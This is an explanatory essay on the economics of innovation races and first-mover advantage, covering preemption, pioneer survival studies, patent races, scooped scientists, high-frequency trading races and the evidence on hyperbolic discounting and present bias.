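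Followers may also gamble. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a race in which competitors can make a risky move whose result varies widely. A follower that is not too far behind then stays in the race, hoping for a lucky result. If the result of the risky move becomes nearly predictable, a tiny lead is decisive again. A firm that will lose by playing safe loses very little more if a gamble fails. This suggests that the least careful competitor in a close race will be the one slightly behind.

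### Why the leader may have less reason to hurry

The racers described so far earn nothing until one of them wins. In many markets, though, one competitor already sells an older product, and the profits from it change that competitor's incentives. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist who invents a better product partly replaces its own sales, which economists call the replacement effect. Twenty years later, according to *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery identified an opposing preemptive effect, in which an established firm, or incumbent, may innovate to keep a newcomer out.

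The preemptive effect is easiest to see in an auction. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, and a patent on a rival product would let a newcomer into the market, leaving the monopolist with 40 and the newcomer with 30. The newcomer would pay up to 30 for the patent, and the monopolist would pay up to 60 to keep the newcomer out, so the monopolist gets the patent. The monopolist would lose more from competition than the newcomer would gain, because competition would reduce their combined profit from 100 to 70.

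Reinganum replied in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (1983) that the conclusion reverses when nobody knows when the invention will arrive. In her model the incumbent invests less than the challenger. Suppose one of the two rivals in the basic patent race already earns 4 a year from an old product, which the discovery will make worthless whichever firm makes it. This firm now spends 10.2 a year and its challenger 11.7, so the incumbent wins slightly less than half the time. Each firm wants to be first, but the incumbent also gains from delay because it keeps selling the old product until the discovery. The preemptive effect is strongest when the invention is a modest improvement that leaves the old product worth selling.

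The best evidence comes from makers of computer disk drives, who repeatedly competed to store more data in the same space. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader innovated more than the leader, as Reinganum's work suggests. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants, conditions in which rivals' moves should matter less. Igami (2013) studied the same industry from 1981 to 1998. Incumbents had a strong reason to preempt entrants and a substantial cost advantage over them, but they still moved later. Igami estimated that the loss of existing sales explained at least 51% of the delay.

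This appears to contradict Grossman and Shapiro, whose leaders work harder than their followers. But their leader is close to a prize that nobody has yet received, so it has good reason to finish. A leading disk-drive maker was already making money from its existing product, which gave it some reason to delay a replacement. Incumbents are not always slow, however. Etro argued in *Innovation by Leaders* that an incumbent invests more than any outsider if it can commit itself to a research budget in advance and anyone is free to enter the race.

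### How the fear of being second uses up the gain from being first

Sometimes the technology already exists, and firms only have to decide when to adopt it. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed this choice for two firms when the cost of adoption falls over time. Waiting saves money, but the firm's rival may adopt first.

Suppose two firms can each buy a machine that costs 240 today and whose price falls 20% a year. The only firm to own one earns 10 a year from it, but once both own one, each earns 4. The discount rate is 5%, so a firm that waits saves about 25% of the price each year, 20% because the machine gets cheaper and 5% in interest. A firm that was sure of being first would buy after about 9 years, when the price had fallen to 40 and the 25% saving from waiting equalled the 10 a year it was giving up. Its rival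 would buy after about 13.5 years, when the price reached 16. In today's money, the first firm makes a profit of 41 and the second makes 33.

Both firms want the 41. If one plans to buy in year 9, the other can buy just before it, and the first can then plan to buy even earlier. This stops only when going first is worth no more than going second. In the example, that happens after 5.8 years, when the machine still costs 75. One firm buys then, the other waits until year 13.5, and each makes 33. The first buyer has used up its extra profit by paying nearly twice as much to get the machine three years sooner. Fudenberg and Tirole call this outcome rent equalization, where a rent is profit beyond what a firm needs to take part.

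First-mover advantage therefore need not show up in the first mover's profits. A firm may spend so much on launching early that its profits show no benefit from being first, even though it chose the launch date in order to be first. Customers still get the new technology sooner.

The result depends on each firm being able to see and respond to what the other does. If both had to commit to dates in advance, as in an earlier model of Reinganum's, one could plan to buy in year 9 and the other in year 13.5, and neither would gain by changing its plan. The first would then keep its 41. The gain from going first must also be large enough. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if it is small, the firms may both wait and adopt together at a late date, because going alone is less profitable than waiting, even at the best moment. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) confirmed that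 preemption is not a product of the unusual mathematics in the original paper. When firms can act only at fixed intervals, there is only one equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy, and it approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's as the intervals shrink.

With three or more firms, preemption can make several of them move together. Suppose a sole owner of the machine earns 10 a year, two owners earn 9 each and three earn 4 each. Being second now pays much more than being third, so the race for second place brings that purchase forward to year 6.6. Buying even earlier would earn a firm only 1 a year more while it was the sole owner, and the machine would cost more, so two firms buy at the same moment. In *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) worked out when such clusters form. They point out that when adoptions sped up after a rival's move, as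 with banks installing cash machines, economists often concluded that firms were learning from each other. Fear of being last could produce the same pattern.

### If nobody else has moved, what do they know?

Learning from rivals can also slow a race down. In an auction for an oil field of unknown size, the winner is often the bidder who overestimated its size the most, which economists call the winner's curse. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) found a similar problem in races where the prize may turn out to be worthless. Two firms each test a project, and only the first to launch can earn anything. If the project is bad, each firm's tests will eventually reveal a flaw, and that firm will leave without announcing it. A firm that hasn't seen its rival launch therefore has to consider whether the rival is still testing or has found a flaw.

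Suppose competing firms are testing a drug that has a 50% chance of being good. Launching it costs 60 and earns the first firm 100 if the drug is good. If the drug is bad, each firm's tests reveal the flaw at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, so after about 17 months each firm has an even chance of having found it. A firm with clean results at that point can be 67% sure that the drug is good, which is above the 60% needed to justify a launch. But suppose a rival with clean results would have launched by then half of the time, and the rival has not launched. This is more likely if the drug is bad, because the rival may have found the flaw, so the firm's confidence falls to 57% and it should keep testing.

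With no rival and a discount rate of 5%, a firm would test the drug for about 5.6 years and launch when it was 94% sure. If it has a rival, waiting until it is more than 60% sure gives the rival a chance to launch first, so in equilibrium firms launch at 60%, when they expect only to break even. If they can see each other's results, they learn twice as fast and reach 60% after about five months. If results are private, no firm can be 60% sure before about ten months, and firms wait even longer when they see that their rivals haven't launched.

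When the first firm to launch takes the whole market, publishing negative results makes firms launch earlier. They end up no better off, because the race to be first cancels the whole benefit of the extra information. A government that minds failed launches more than the firms do would prefer the results to stay private. Paying firms to publish their failures does not help, since fear of a rival launching first still determines when they launch. Publication can be the better policy when the second firm to launch also earns a good return. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore advise governments to weaken winner-takes-all competition first, for instance through patent rules, and to regulate transparency only once competition is milder.

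## How much is being first worth when it is measured?

How hard rivals race depends on the gap between the winner's reward and the runner-up's. The models above assume a gap, and many assume that the runner-up gets nothing. The real gap is hard to measure because there is little evidence about the losers. Whoever comes first may also be more capable than the rest, and might have done well without being first. Researchers have found ways around these problems in product markets, patents, science and stock trading.

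### Why a pioneer might win or lose

Marketing researchers call the first firm to sell a new kind of product a pioneer. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, trace first-mover advantage to four mechanisms. Two are switching costs and network effects. The third is a lead in technology, which a pioneer can keep through patents, secrecy or experience. The fourth is that a pioneer can take scarce assets, such as the best sites or the supply of a raw material, before competitors do. A place in customers' minds can be such an asset. Discount grocery chains that arrived early in Trondheim, Norway, kept an advantage over later ones even though their shops were much the same.

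Other mechanisms help later entrants. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, point out that a later entrant can benefit from the pioneer's spending, wait until it is clear what customers want, and enter with newer technology while the pioneer is slow to adapt. Docutel made the original automatic teller machines but lost its place in the market when electronic money transfers required computer systems instead.

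UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage Once Unquestioned Lost Its Grip* calls Lieberman "arguably the field's loudest skeptic". He and Montgomery recall that companies and investors in the 1990s hurried to be first on the internet without asking which mechanism would protect their lead. They advise suspicion whenever someone claims a first-mover advantage without naming such a mechanism.

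### What the early studies left out

Early researchers compared market shares in large business databases and found that pioneers did very well. They most often used PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), in which managers described their own businesses. Among 371 consumer-goods businesses in PIMS, pioneers had an average market share of 29%, early followers 17% and late entrants 12%. Researchers using another private database estimated that the second brand in a market gets 71% of the pioneer's share and the third gets 58%. The magazine *Advertising Age* reported that 19 of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923 still led in 1983.

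Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, objected that the databases contained only businesses that had survived. The databases also depended on managers to say whether their own firm had been a pioneer. In PIMS, 52% of businesses claimed to be pioneers, sometimes several in the same market.

Golder and Tellis instead consulted accounts written when each market was young, drawing on 450 articles and 125 books. A 1960s magazine, for example, described Howard Johnson's as a "pioneer in restaurant franchising" and the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants. A reader today would probably think that description meant McDonald's.

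One study covered 50 kinds of product and had enough information on 36 to measure how the pioneers fared. It counted a pioneer as a failure if its brand was no longer sold under its original name. It also recorded the early leader, the brand with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share, failures included | 10% | 28% |
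| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

On average, early leaders entered their markets 13 years after the pioneers. Trommer's Red Letter, the first light beer, went on sale 14 years before Miller Lite, which an earlier study had mistaken for the pioneer. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers. In markets that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for only five years. Golder and Tellis could clearly credit a lasting lead to being first for only one brand, Crisco cooking fat.

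### How survivors mislead

Failed pioneers account for about half of the difference between the 10% average market share in this study and the roughly 30% in earlier ones. The 19 pioneers that survived had an average share of 19%, and the 17 that failed had none.

Leaving out failures can reverse the comparison between pioneers and followers. Suppose that half of all pioneers fail and the other half get 20% of their market, while every follower survives with a 15% share. A researcher who looks only at surviving firms will find that pioneers do better, by 20% to 15%. But a firm can expect an average share of 10% if it goes first and 15% if it waits.

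Golder and Tellis's own comparison has a similar weakness. An early leader is by definition a brand that had already done well, so the 8% failure rate is weak evidence about the prospects of a firm that decides to enter late. Their evidence on pioneers is stronger, because they chose the pioneers without regard to later success. They even included several famous ones, which should have raised the group's average.

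The results also depend on how broadly researchers define a market. Golder and Tellis treat 3M's Thermofax as the pioneer of copying machines and Xerox as a late entrant, while Lieberman and Montgomery consider Xerox the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis answer that if categories are narrow enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of something, so nobody can test whether pioneers have an advantage. In the Los Angeles Times (1996), a critic said that the 47% failure rate was overstated because many start-ups that go out of business were sold at a profit.

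The evidence that pioneers earn higher profits is more mixed than the evidence that they gain market share. A study of PIMS data that accounted for the possibility that abler firms choose to go first found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. A study of foreign investors in China found that early entrants had a small advantage in market share and little in profit. Being first may still have value, because firms may have spent the gain on entering early, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model.

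### Which pioneers last

A pioneer's prospects depend partly on how fast the technology changes and whether customers agree about what makes a product better. Lieberman and Montgomery cite Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla among those who argue this. When products improve quickly and customers rank them the same way, a newcomer with a better product can take the pioneer's customers. When tastes differ, a pioneer can keep the customers who like its version. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* supports this with data on 36 kinds of product. Pioneers did better where customers cared more about variety, did worse where they cared more about quality, and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. This fits Golder and Tellis's finding that 67% of pioneers failed in durable goods such as dishwashers, but 28% in goods such as soft drinks and detergent.

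Network effects protect pioneers less reliably than the theory of tipping might suggest. In a study of 45 office products and consumer durables, pioneers survived for less time on average where network effects were stronger, but pioneers of radically new or technologically advanced products survived longer. Compatibility may explain part of this. Strong network effects helped pioneers when a new generation of a product worked with the old one but competing brands did not work with each other. They hurt pioneers when competing brands worked with each other but new generations did not work with old ones, since followers could then share the pioneer's network.

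A pioneer's product can also be ready before the things it depends on. Makers of the machines that print circuits on silicon chips gained nothing from releasing a new generation early if suppliers had not yet solved the problems with the masks and chemicals it needed.

A pioneer's advantage fades over time. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* (Huff and Robinson, 1994) studied surviving brands of 34 frequently purchased consumer goods. The longer a pioneer had the market to itself, the larger its advantage in market share, but second entrants had caught up after more than two decades. Pioneers' time without competitors has also shortened. In a study of 46 major new products, the average wait before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

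### Patent races decided by a few months

A patent is closer to the single prize in the race models, and patent records include some of the losers. The American patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so two firms can apply for the same invention without knowing about each other. The examiner of the later application rejects any claim that the earlier one already covers, and cites the earlier one. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, searched more than four million documents written by examiners for these rejections. They counted two applications as a race if the firms had filed them within 18 months of each other. By this definition, 10% to 11% of patents were in races. The share was about 16% in computing and 5% in biotechnology.

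To measure the value of winning, they compared only firms that filed within six months of each other, a gap short enough that a lawyer's illness could change the order. The firms were also very similar before the race, and the hundred largest patenting companies won and lost about as often as they would have by coin toss. Any later difference between winners and losers is therefore probably due to the order in which they filed.

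In these close races, 33% of losers abandoned their applications, compared with 18% of winners. Losers that continued waited about eight months longer for a patent, and it covered less. Winners were 11% more likely to do further research on the invention, and did 14% more of it. The losers' later patents were less similar to their original ones, which suggests that they were looking for ways around the winner's patent. Thompson writes in IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) that racing firms also patent more than others and seem to do so in smaller steps.

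About two-thirds of the losers still received a patent, because two firms working on the same problem rarely produce exactly the same invention. Cardiac Pacemakers and Pacesetter applied eight months apart for patents on ways to detect events in the heart. Both received patents, but Pacesetter had to give up some of its claims. In slides for a talk, Thompson and Kuhn (2019) contrast "Winner Takes All" in theory with "Winner Takes More" in practice.

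They found no effect of winning a race on a firm's total research spending or profits. Large firms enter many races and win about half of them, so a single result hardly matters to the whole company. A start-up with one invention may have far more at stake, but the company-wide comparison covers only publicly listed firms.

The method also misses firms that drop out before applying, as followers often do in Fudenberg and colleagues' models. The 14% figure is probably also too low because it excludes races in which the loser abandoned its application.

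### What scooped scientists lose

Scientists compete for credit more than for profit, and they say they have been scooped when someone else publishes their discovery first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured what scientists lose by being scooped in structural biology, where researchers determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until about the time of publication. Two teams can therefore finish the same protein before either knows about the other. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

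Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners, or about 44% of each pair's total. They were only slightly less likely to be published, but nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. Among papers in the same journal, the citation gap was only 4%. Most of the penalty therefore comes from the decisions of editors and reviewers, who could choose to treat second-place papers more favorably.

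Reputation also affects how credit is divided. A well-known laboratory that scooped an obscure one received 65% of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that scooped a well-known one received only 46%. Scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations on their later work, and novices received 34% fewer.

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen if a competitor published first.

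| | Scientists' estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that a scooped paper is still published | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by a scooped paper | 59% | 21% |

The expected loss from being scooped is the chance of being scooped multiplied by the share of citations lost. It is about 16% by the scientists' estimates and 0.6% by the measured values, so the typical respondent overestimates it by a factor of about 25. Scientists who act on such beliefs will hurry much more than the real rewards justify.

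These races were all nearly over when one team lost, so the measured penalty is smaller than the penalty for being scooped earlier. Teams scooped after collecting their data but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped after depositing. Many used the extra time to add structures or say more about what the protein does, and so recovered part of the lost credit.

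### Publish now or let the idea mature?

A scientist with a new idea can publish it at once or keep improving it and risk somebody else publishing first. Charles Darwin wanted to write a full account of his theory of evolution, but decided to publish a short sketch after Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper with much the same theory in 1858. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) models this choice. In the model, each researcher has a breakthrough at a random time, keeps it secret, and decides how long to let it mature. Only the first to publish is rewarded, and the reward is larger if the idea is more mature.

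Researchers in this model should keep working as long as the idea's value is growing faster than the discount rate plus the risk of being scooped. Suppose an idea would be worth 100 if perfected, and is worth 63 after one year of work, 86 after two and 95 after three. At those points its value is growing at 58%, 16% and 5% a year. A scientist with no rival and a discount rate of 5% would publish after about three years. If a rival may publish the same result at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, and the loser gets nothing, the scientist should publish when growth falls to 55%, after about one year.

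Hill and Stein's results can be used to model a milder race, in which a scooped scientist publishes at once and receives a fixed share of what the paper would otherwise have earned. The risk of being scooped then matters only in proportion to the share the scientist loses.

| Rival | Share the loser keeps | Time before publishing | Value of the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.0 years | 95 |
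| Yes | 79%, as measured | 2.0 years | 87 |
| Yes | 41%, as scientists expect | 1.4 years | 74 |
| Yes | Nothing | 1.0 year | 65 |

In this example, scientists who are too pessimistic about second place lose about seven months of work on each idea. When the loser gets nothing, even a perfectly patient scientist would publish only about three weeks later than one with a discount rate of 5%.

In the model, faster discovery can also produce worse research, because more frequent breakthroughs make a rival more likely to have the same idea, and everyone publishes sooner. Bobtcheff and her co-authors add that better tools for developing ideas can offset this, because a researcher then gains more from each month of waiting.

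### Faster and poorer structures

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tests whether competition has this effect. Each structure in the Protein Data Bank comes with objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's scientific potential from what was known before the work began, including how many papers already existed on it, and compared proteins with high and low potential. The high-potential proteins were 60% more likely to be in a race. Researchers finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, a large difference.

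The relationship between a protein's potential and the quality of the work was weaker for publicly funded groups whose task is to map many kinds of protein and who care less about publishing first. If quality fell only because promising proteins were harder to work on, these groups' work should have suffered as much. In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project appeared. Scientists in several fields expected to work faster and make fewer quality checks when the project seemed more competitive.

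Other teams later redid most of the poor structures, which eventually recovered most of the lost quality. But improving a structure usually requires a new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that these repeat experiments have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. It would have been cheaper for the original teams to take more time.

Competition can also make research less reliable by rewarding small studies, which take less time. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulated a population of scientists in which successful habits spread. Rewarding scientists for being first led to smaller samples, and greater rewards for coming second reduced the effect.

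### Races that last a few millionths of a second

In stock trading, being first can matter even when competitors act at almost the same time. When new information makes an offer to sell shares too cheap, fast traders race to accept it while the firm that made it races to cancel. Ordinary market data record only the winner. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) also identifies the losers, using the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts. The data covered 43 trading days in 2015 and 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

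Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute in the shares of each of the hundred largest companies on the exchange. The typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. At a discount rate of 5% a year, receiving a trillion pounds ten millionths of a second late costs about 1.5p, so the value of winning a race comes almost entirely from finishing ahead of rivals.

The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount a price can change). But races made up about a fifth of all trading, and about $5 billion a year was at stake in them across the world's stock markets. They added about £50 to the cost of trading £1 million of shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that a market designed to prevent races would reduce the cost of trading promptly by 17%. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses, so much of their spending on speed probably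 cancels out, as the overtime does in the two-firm example.

Arbitrum, a network for processing cryptocurrency transactions, began letting traders bid for a 200-millisecond advantage that lasts one minute. Before the auctions, traders sent several copies of the same transaction in the hope that one would arrive first, and paid fees on those that failed. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2026) compared Arbitrum with similar networks and found that traders sent fewer copies after the auctions began. The network also earned more, because the auctions turned part of the money wasted on racing into revenue.

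### The cost of arriving too late

A firm that arrives after the prize is gone loses whatever it spent trying to win it. A stock trader who loses a race loses almost nothing on that attempt, because a failed order on an ordinary exchange is free, though the trader still has to pay for fast equipment. A laboratory that loses a race may lose years of work. Papers scooped before submission to a top journal rarely, if ever, appear there, but some that are already well into review when they are scooped still do.

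When there are more than two competitors, the gap between second and third can matter more than the gap between first and second. Among money market funds, which are easy to copy, the first fund of a given kind had an average market share of 29.2%, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%. The gap was therefore 10 percentage points between first and second, and 13.5 between second and third. Firms in such a market have more reason to avoid being third than to try to be first, which is the condition under which the rivals in Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's model move at the same time.

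### The advantage of being the last mover

Arriving late can also be an advantage. In *Zero to One* (2014), the investor Peter Thiel argues that it is better to be the last mover, the firm that makes the last great development in a market and then earns profits for years or decades. He sees moving first as only a means to that end, because most of a company's value lies in its future profits, which it loses if a rival displaces it.

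In Golder and Tellis's figures for markets that began after the Second World War, pioneers typically led for five years, and early leaders entered about five years after them. As an illustration, if leading the market is worth 10 a year, the pioneer leads for the first five years, and the next firm leads from then on, then at a discount rate of 5% the pioneer's years of leadership are worth about 43 today and its successor's about 157. The pioneer's position is worth more only if the discount rate is above about 15%.

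Late entrants can also spend less. In studies of patented products in the early 1980s, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that imitators could copy an innovation for about 65% of what it had cost the original firm, and that they had copied 60% of the innovations within four years. If a product costs 100 to develop and 65 to copy, and the pioneer earns 10 a year from having the market to itself, it needs a head start of three and a half years to recover the extra 35. The average pioneer had about that long between 1967 and 1986. According to Cahill's *Pioneer advantage* (1996), later entrants can wait through a new product's "long useless stage" and enter with an improved version when sales begin to grow. The Japanese electronics company Matsushita was so well known for letting Sony innovate first that it was nicknamed *maneshita denki*, "electronics that have been copied".

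Nobody can identify the last mover until a market has stopped changing, however, so examples of last movers are always successes. They leave out the many firms that entered late and failed, just as the early studies left out failed pioneers. Golder and Tellis think that early leaders succeeded because they committed large resources to building the market, which cheap copying alone does not do. Lieberman and Montgomery suggest that a follower should enter when a dominant design emerges, a version of the product that suits most customers at a fairly low cost. By then, earlier entrants will have made most of the mistakes. But where network effects are strong, the market may tip at about the same time, and a firm that waits to be sure of the design may find that customers have already settled on a competitor's.

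## What is hyperbolic discounting, and how strong is the evidence for it?

Whether a firm should enter a market early or wait to be the last mover depends partly on its discount rate, and every calculation so far has used the same rate for every delay. According to *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015), psychologists studying animals in the 1960s and 1970s proposed hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate is higher for short delays than for long ones, and others later applied it to people. Hyperbolic discounting concerns only when a reward arrives, so it can affect a person who has no rivals.

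### Why a preference can reverse

The simplest version of the theory is

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where k measures impatience. If k is 0.1 a day, a reward of 100 is worth 50 when it is ten days away and 25 when it is thirty days away. Dividing the slope of the formula by the value gives the discount rate at any delay, which is

discount rate = k / (1 + k × delay)

This person's daily discount rate rises as a reward gets closer, from 2.5% when it is thirty days away to 5% at ten days and 10% when it is about to arrive.

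Suppose the same person can have 100 on a certain day or 130 five days after it.

| Days until the 100 is available | Value of the 100 | Value of the 130 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 130 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 130 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 100 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 86.7 | 100 |

From a month away, the extra 30 seems worth a five-day wait, but once the 100 is less than 6.7 days away, the person prefers the 100. Economists call this a preference reversal. It cannot happen with a constant discount rate, because anyone whose rate is above 5.4% a day always prefers the 100, and anyone whose rate is lower always prefers the 130.

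### A bias towards now

Economists mostly use a two-part formula that is easier to work with. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied it to the conflict between a person's present and future wishes. A reward available now counts in full, and a reward A that arrives after t periods has the value

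β × A / (1 + r)ᵗ

When β is 1, this is exponential discounting. When β is below 1, the person is present-biased, because every delayed outcome loses the same extra fraction of its value.

Suppose β is 0.7 and r is zero. While both rewards are in the future, the 100 is worth 70 and the 130 is worth 91. On the day the 100 becomes available, it is worth the full 100 and the 130 is still worth 91, so the person takes the 100. With a β of 0.8, the 130 would be worth 104 on that day, so the person would wait.

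In this example, the hyperbola predicts that people change their minds about a week ahead, while the β formula predicts that they do so only once the smaller reward is available. O'Donoghue and Rabin think the β formula describes people better, since nearly all the departure from a constant rate seems to involve the present moment. When experimenters put a short delay before both rewards, they often find little evidence against exponential discounting, as the β formula predicts. But few experiments can show which formula fits better because, as Cheung (2024) explains in *Time Preference*, psychologists vary the length of the delay and economists vary whether the sooner reward is immediate.

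Both formulas avoid a problem with constant discount rates. At a constant rate, someone who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow must care about 40 times as much about today as about the same day next year. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that nobody discounts the future that steeply. Any noticeable impatience over a day or a week is therefore evidence against a constant rate, even without an observed preference reversal.

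### Knowing one's own impatience

A person is time-inconsistent if their preferences change merely because time passes. Strotz's work in the 1950s showed that such people would want to restrict their own future choices. Laibson quotes Strotz admitting to having his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner.

Only people who foresee the change will want such restrictions. Suppose that, thirty days ahead, the person in the table can sign a contract that rules out taking the 100. A sophisticated person knows that without the contract they will take the 100, which is worth 25 to them at that point. A payment of 112.5 on the later date is also worth 25, so they would give up as much as 17.5 of the 130 for the contract. A naive person expects to wait for the 130 anyway, so they would pay nothing for the contract, and they take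 the 100 when the day comes.

Most people are probably somewhere between naive and sophisticated about their own present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that real people predict hundreds of times that they will start a diet tomorrow and then don't, which neither exponential discounters nor sophisticated people would do. They add that naivety is hard to measure, because researchers need to know what people expected to do as well as what they did.

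Laibson saw signs of sophistication in how Americans save. In 1994, American households held over two-thirds of their domestic assets in forms that are hard to spend quickly, such as pensions and houses. He compared these to the goose that laid golden eggs, since their owners benefit over many years but lose a lot by cashing in at once. However, such assets also tend to pay better returns, and O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that naive people might buy them for that reason, expecting not to need the money for a long time.

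### Early answers about money

In 1981, the economist Richard Thaler published a small survey that became a standard illustration of falling discount rates. He asked people how much they would need to receive later for it to be as attractive as $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. *Exponential discounting anomalies* describes another version, in which people wanted $30 after three months and $60 after a year, implying annual rates of 277% and 139%.

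The answers clearly do not fit a constant rate, but they do not fit either of the other formulas well. A hyperbola that matches the one-month answer has a k of 4 a year, and somebody with that k would want $615 to wait ten years. The β formula does worse, because if it matches the answers for one month and one year, it predicts that people would want about $400,000 to wait ten years. The survey shows that measured rates fall as delays get longer, but it is poor evidence for any particular curve.

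Thaler's questions were also hypothetical, and money is a poor way to study patience. As Ramsey's argument about interest implies, people who can borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at market rates, then spend it when they like. Unless they are short of cash, their choices need not reflect how they value enjoyment now and later. They may also doubt that an experimenter will pay them in a year, or dislike the trouble of collecting the money. Either would make an immediate payment more attractive, and a researcher could mistake this for present bias.

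### Money and work compared

*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) avoided much of this problem by asking people when they wanted to do tedious work. The researchers recruited 102 participants in Berkeley for seven weeks and promised $100 at the end to those who finished, so the pay did not depend on when they did the work. The tasks were to transcribe rows of blurry Greek letters or to complete lines in Tetris, and each took just under a minute.

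In the first week, participants divided up to 50 tasks between the second and third weeks. Each task they took off the second week added between half a task and one and a half tasks to the third, depending on the exchange rate. In the second week they divided the tasks again, and the experimenters then picked one decision from either week at random for them to carry out. On average, participants had planned to do 26.6 tasks in the second week, but on the day they chose to do 24.1, about 9% fewer.

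This corresponds to a β of 0.89, so work due a week later seemed about 11% less burdensome than the same work today. The same people also divided sums of money between dates, with some sums payable in cash immediately. Their β for money was 0.97. For choices with three-week delays alone, it was 0.99, which Augenblick and colleagues could not distinguish from 1. People with a strong present bias about work were no more likely than others to have a strong one about money.

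In the fourth week, participants could choose to make their earlier plan much more likely to count than the one they made on the day. When this was free, 59% accepted, and they tended to be the people whose plans had shifted towards doing less work now. This is what we would expect if they were sophisticated, meaning aware of their own tendency to put off work. But when it cost 25 cents, 91% declined. Either most participants did not expect their change of mind to matter much, or the offer was too crude to show how much they valued commitment.

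Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. All the experiments used the same method, in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. The average β was about 0.95. It was 0.98 for money, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, and 0.88 for work.

The figure for work is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from only 24 estimates and the less precise ones tended to find a stronger bias. We would expect this pattern if researchers were less likely to report imprecise results that showed no bias. Two corrections for selective reporting gave a β for work of 0.90 and 0.93, but a third gave 0.99, which would mean almost no bias. Imai and colleagues judge that selective reporting is modest and that β for work is about 0.90 to 0.93.

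Other details of the experiments could make the bias look too small. Imai and colleagues found a stronger present bias about money when participants received the "immediate" payment by the end of the session instead of later that day. This suggests that people may treat only the next few hours as "now", and that some experiments paid them too late to detect the bias. Reddinger (2025), in which participants had to do about thirty to fifty minutes of work, found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain. Experimenters usually carry out only one of a participant's many choices, as Augenblick and colleagues did, so participants can't be certain that any particular choice will count.

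### The same people, asked differently

Even the shape of the discount curve depends on which question people answer. In *Patience auctions*, Olivola and Wang (2015) had Princeton students compete for a delayed reward. The most patient bidder won it, and everyone else received $10 immediately. Depending on the auction, students bid either the smallest sum they would accept after a fixed delay or the longest time they would wait for a fixed sum.

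Exponential discounting best described fewer than 10% of the students when they bid money, but between a third and a half when they bid time. Under the exponential model, they also appeared about 1.8 times as impatient when bidding time. The formula that best described a student's money bids did not help predict which formula would best describe their time bids. A hyperbolic curve fitted to one set of questions may therefore poorly predict how the same people would behave in another situation.

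One possible explanation, from Ebert and Prelec's *The Fragility of Time* (2007), is that people pay too little attention to the length of a delay and tend to treat the future as one undivided "later". In their formula, a reward after a delay t keeps a fraction e^(−(at)ᵇ) of its value, where a measures impatience and b measures sensitivity to time. When b is 1, this is exponential discounting.

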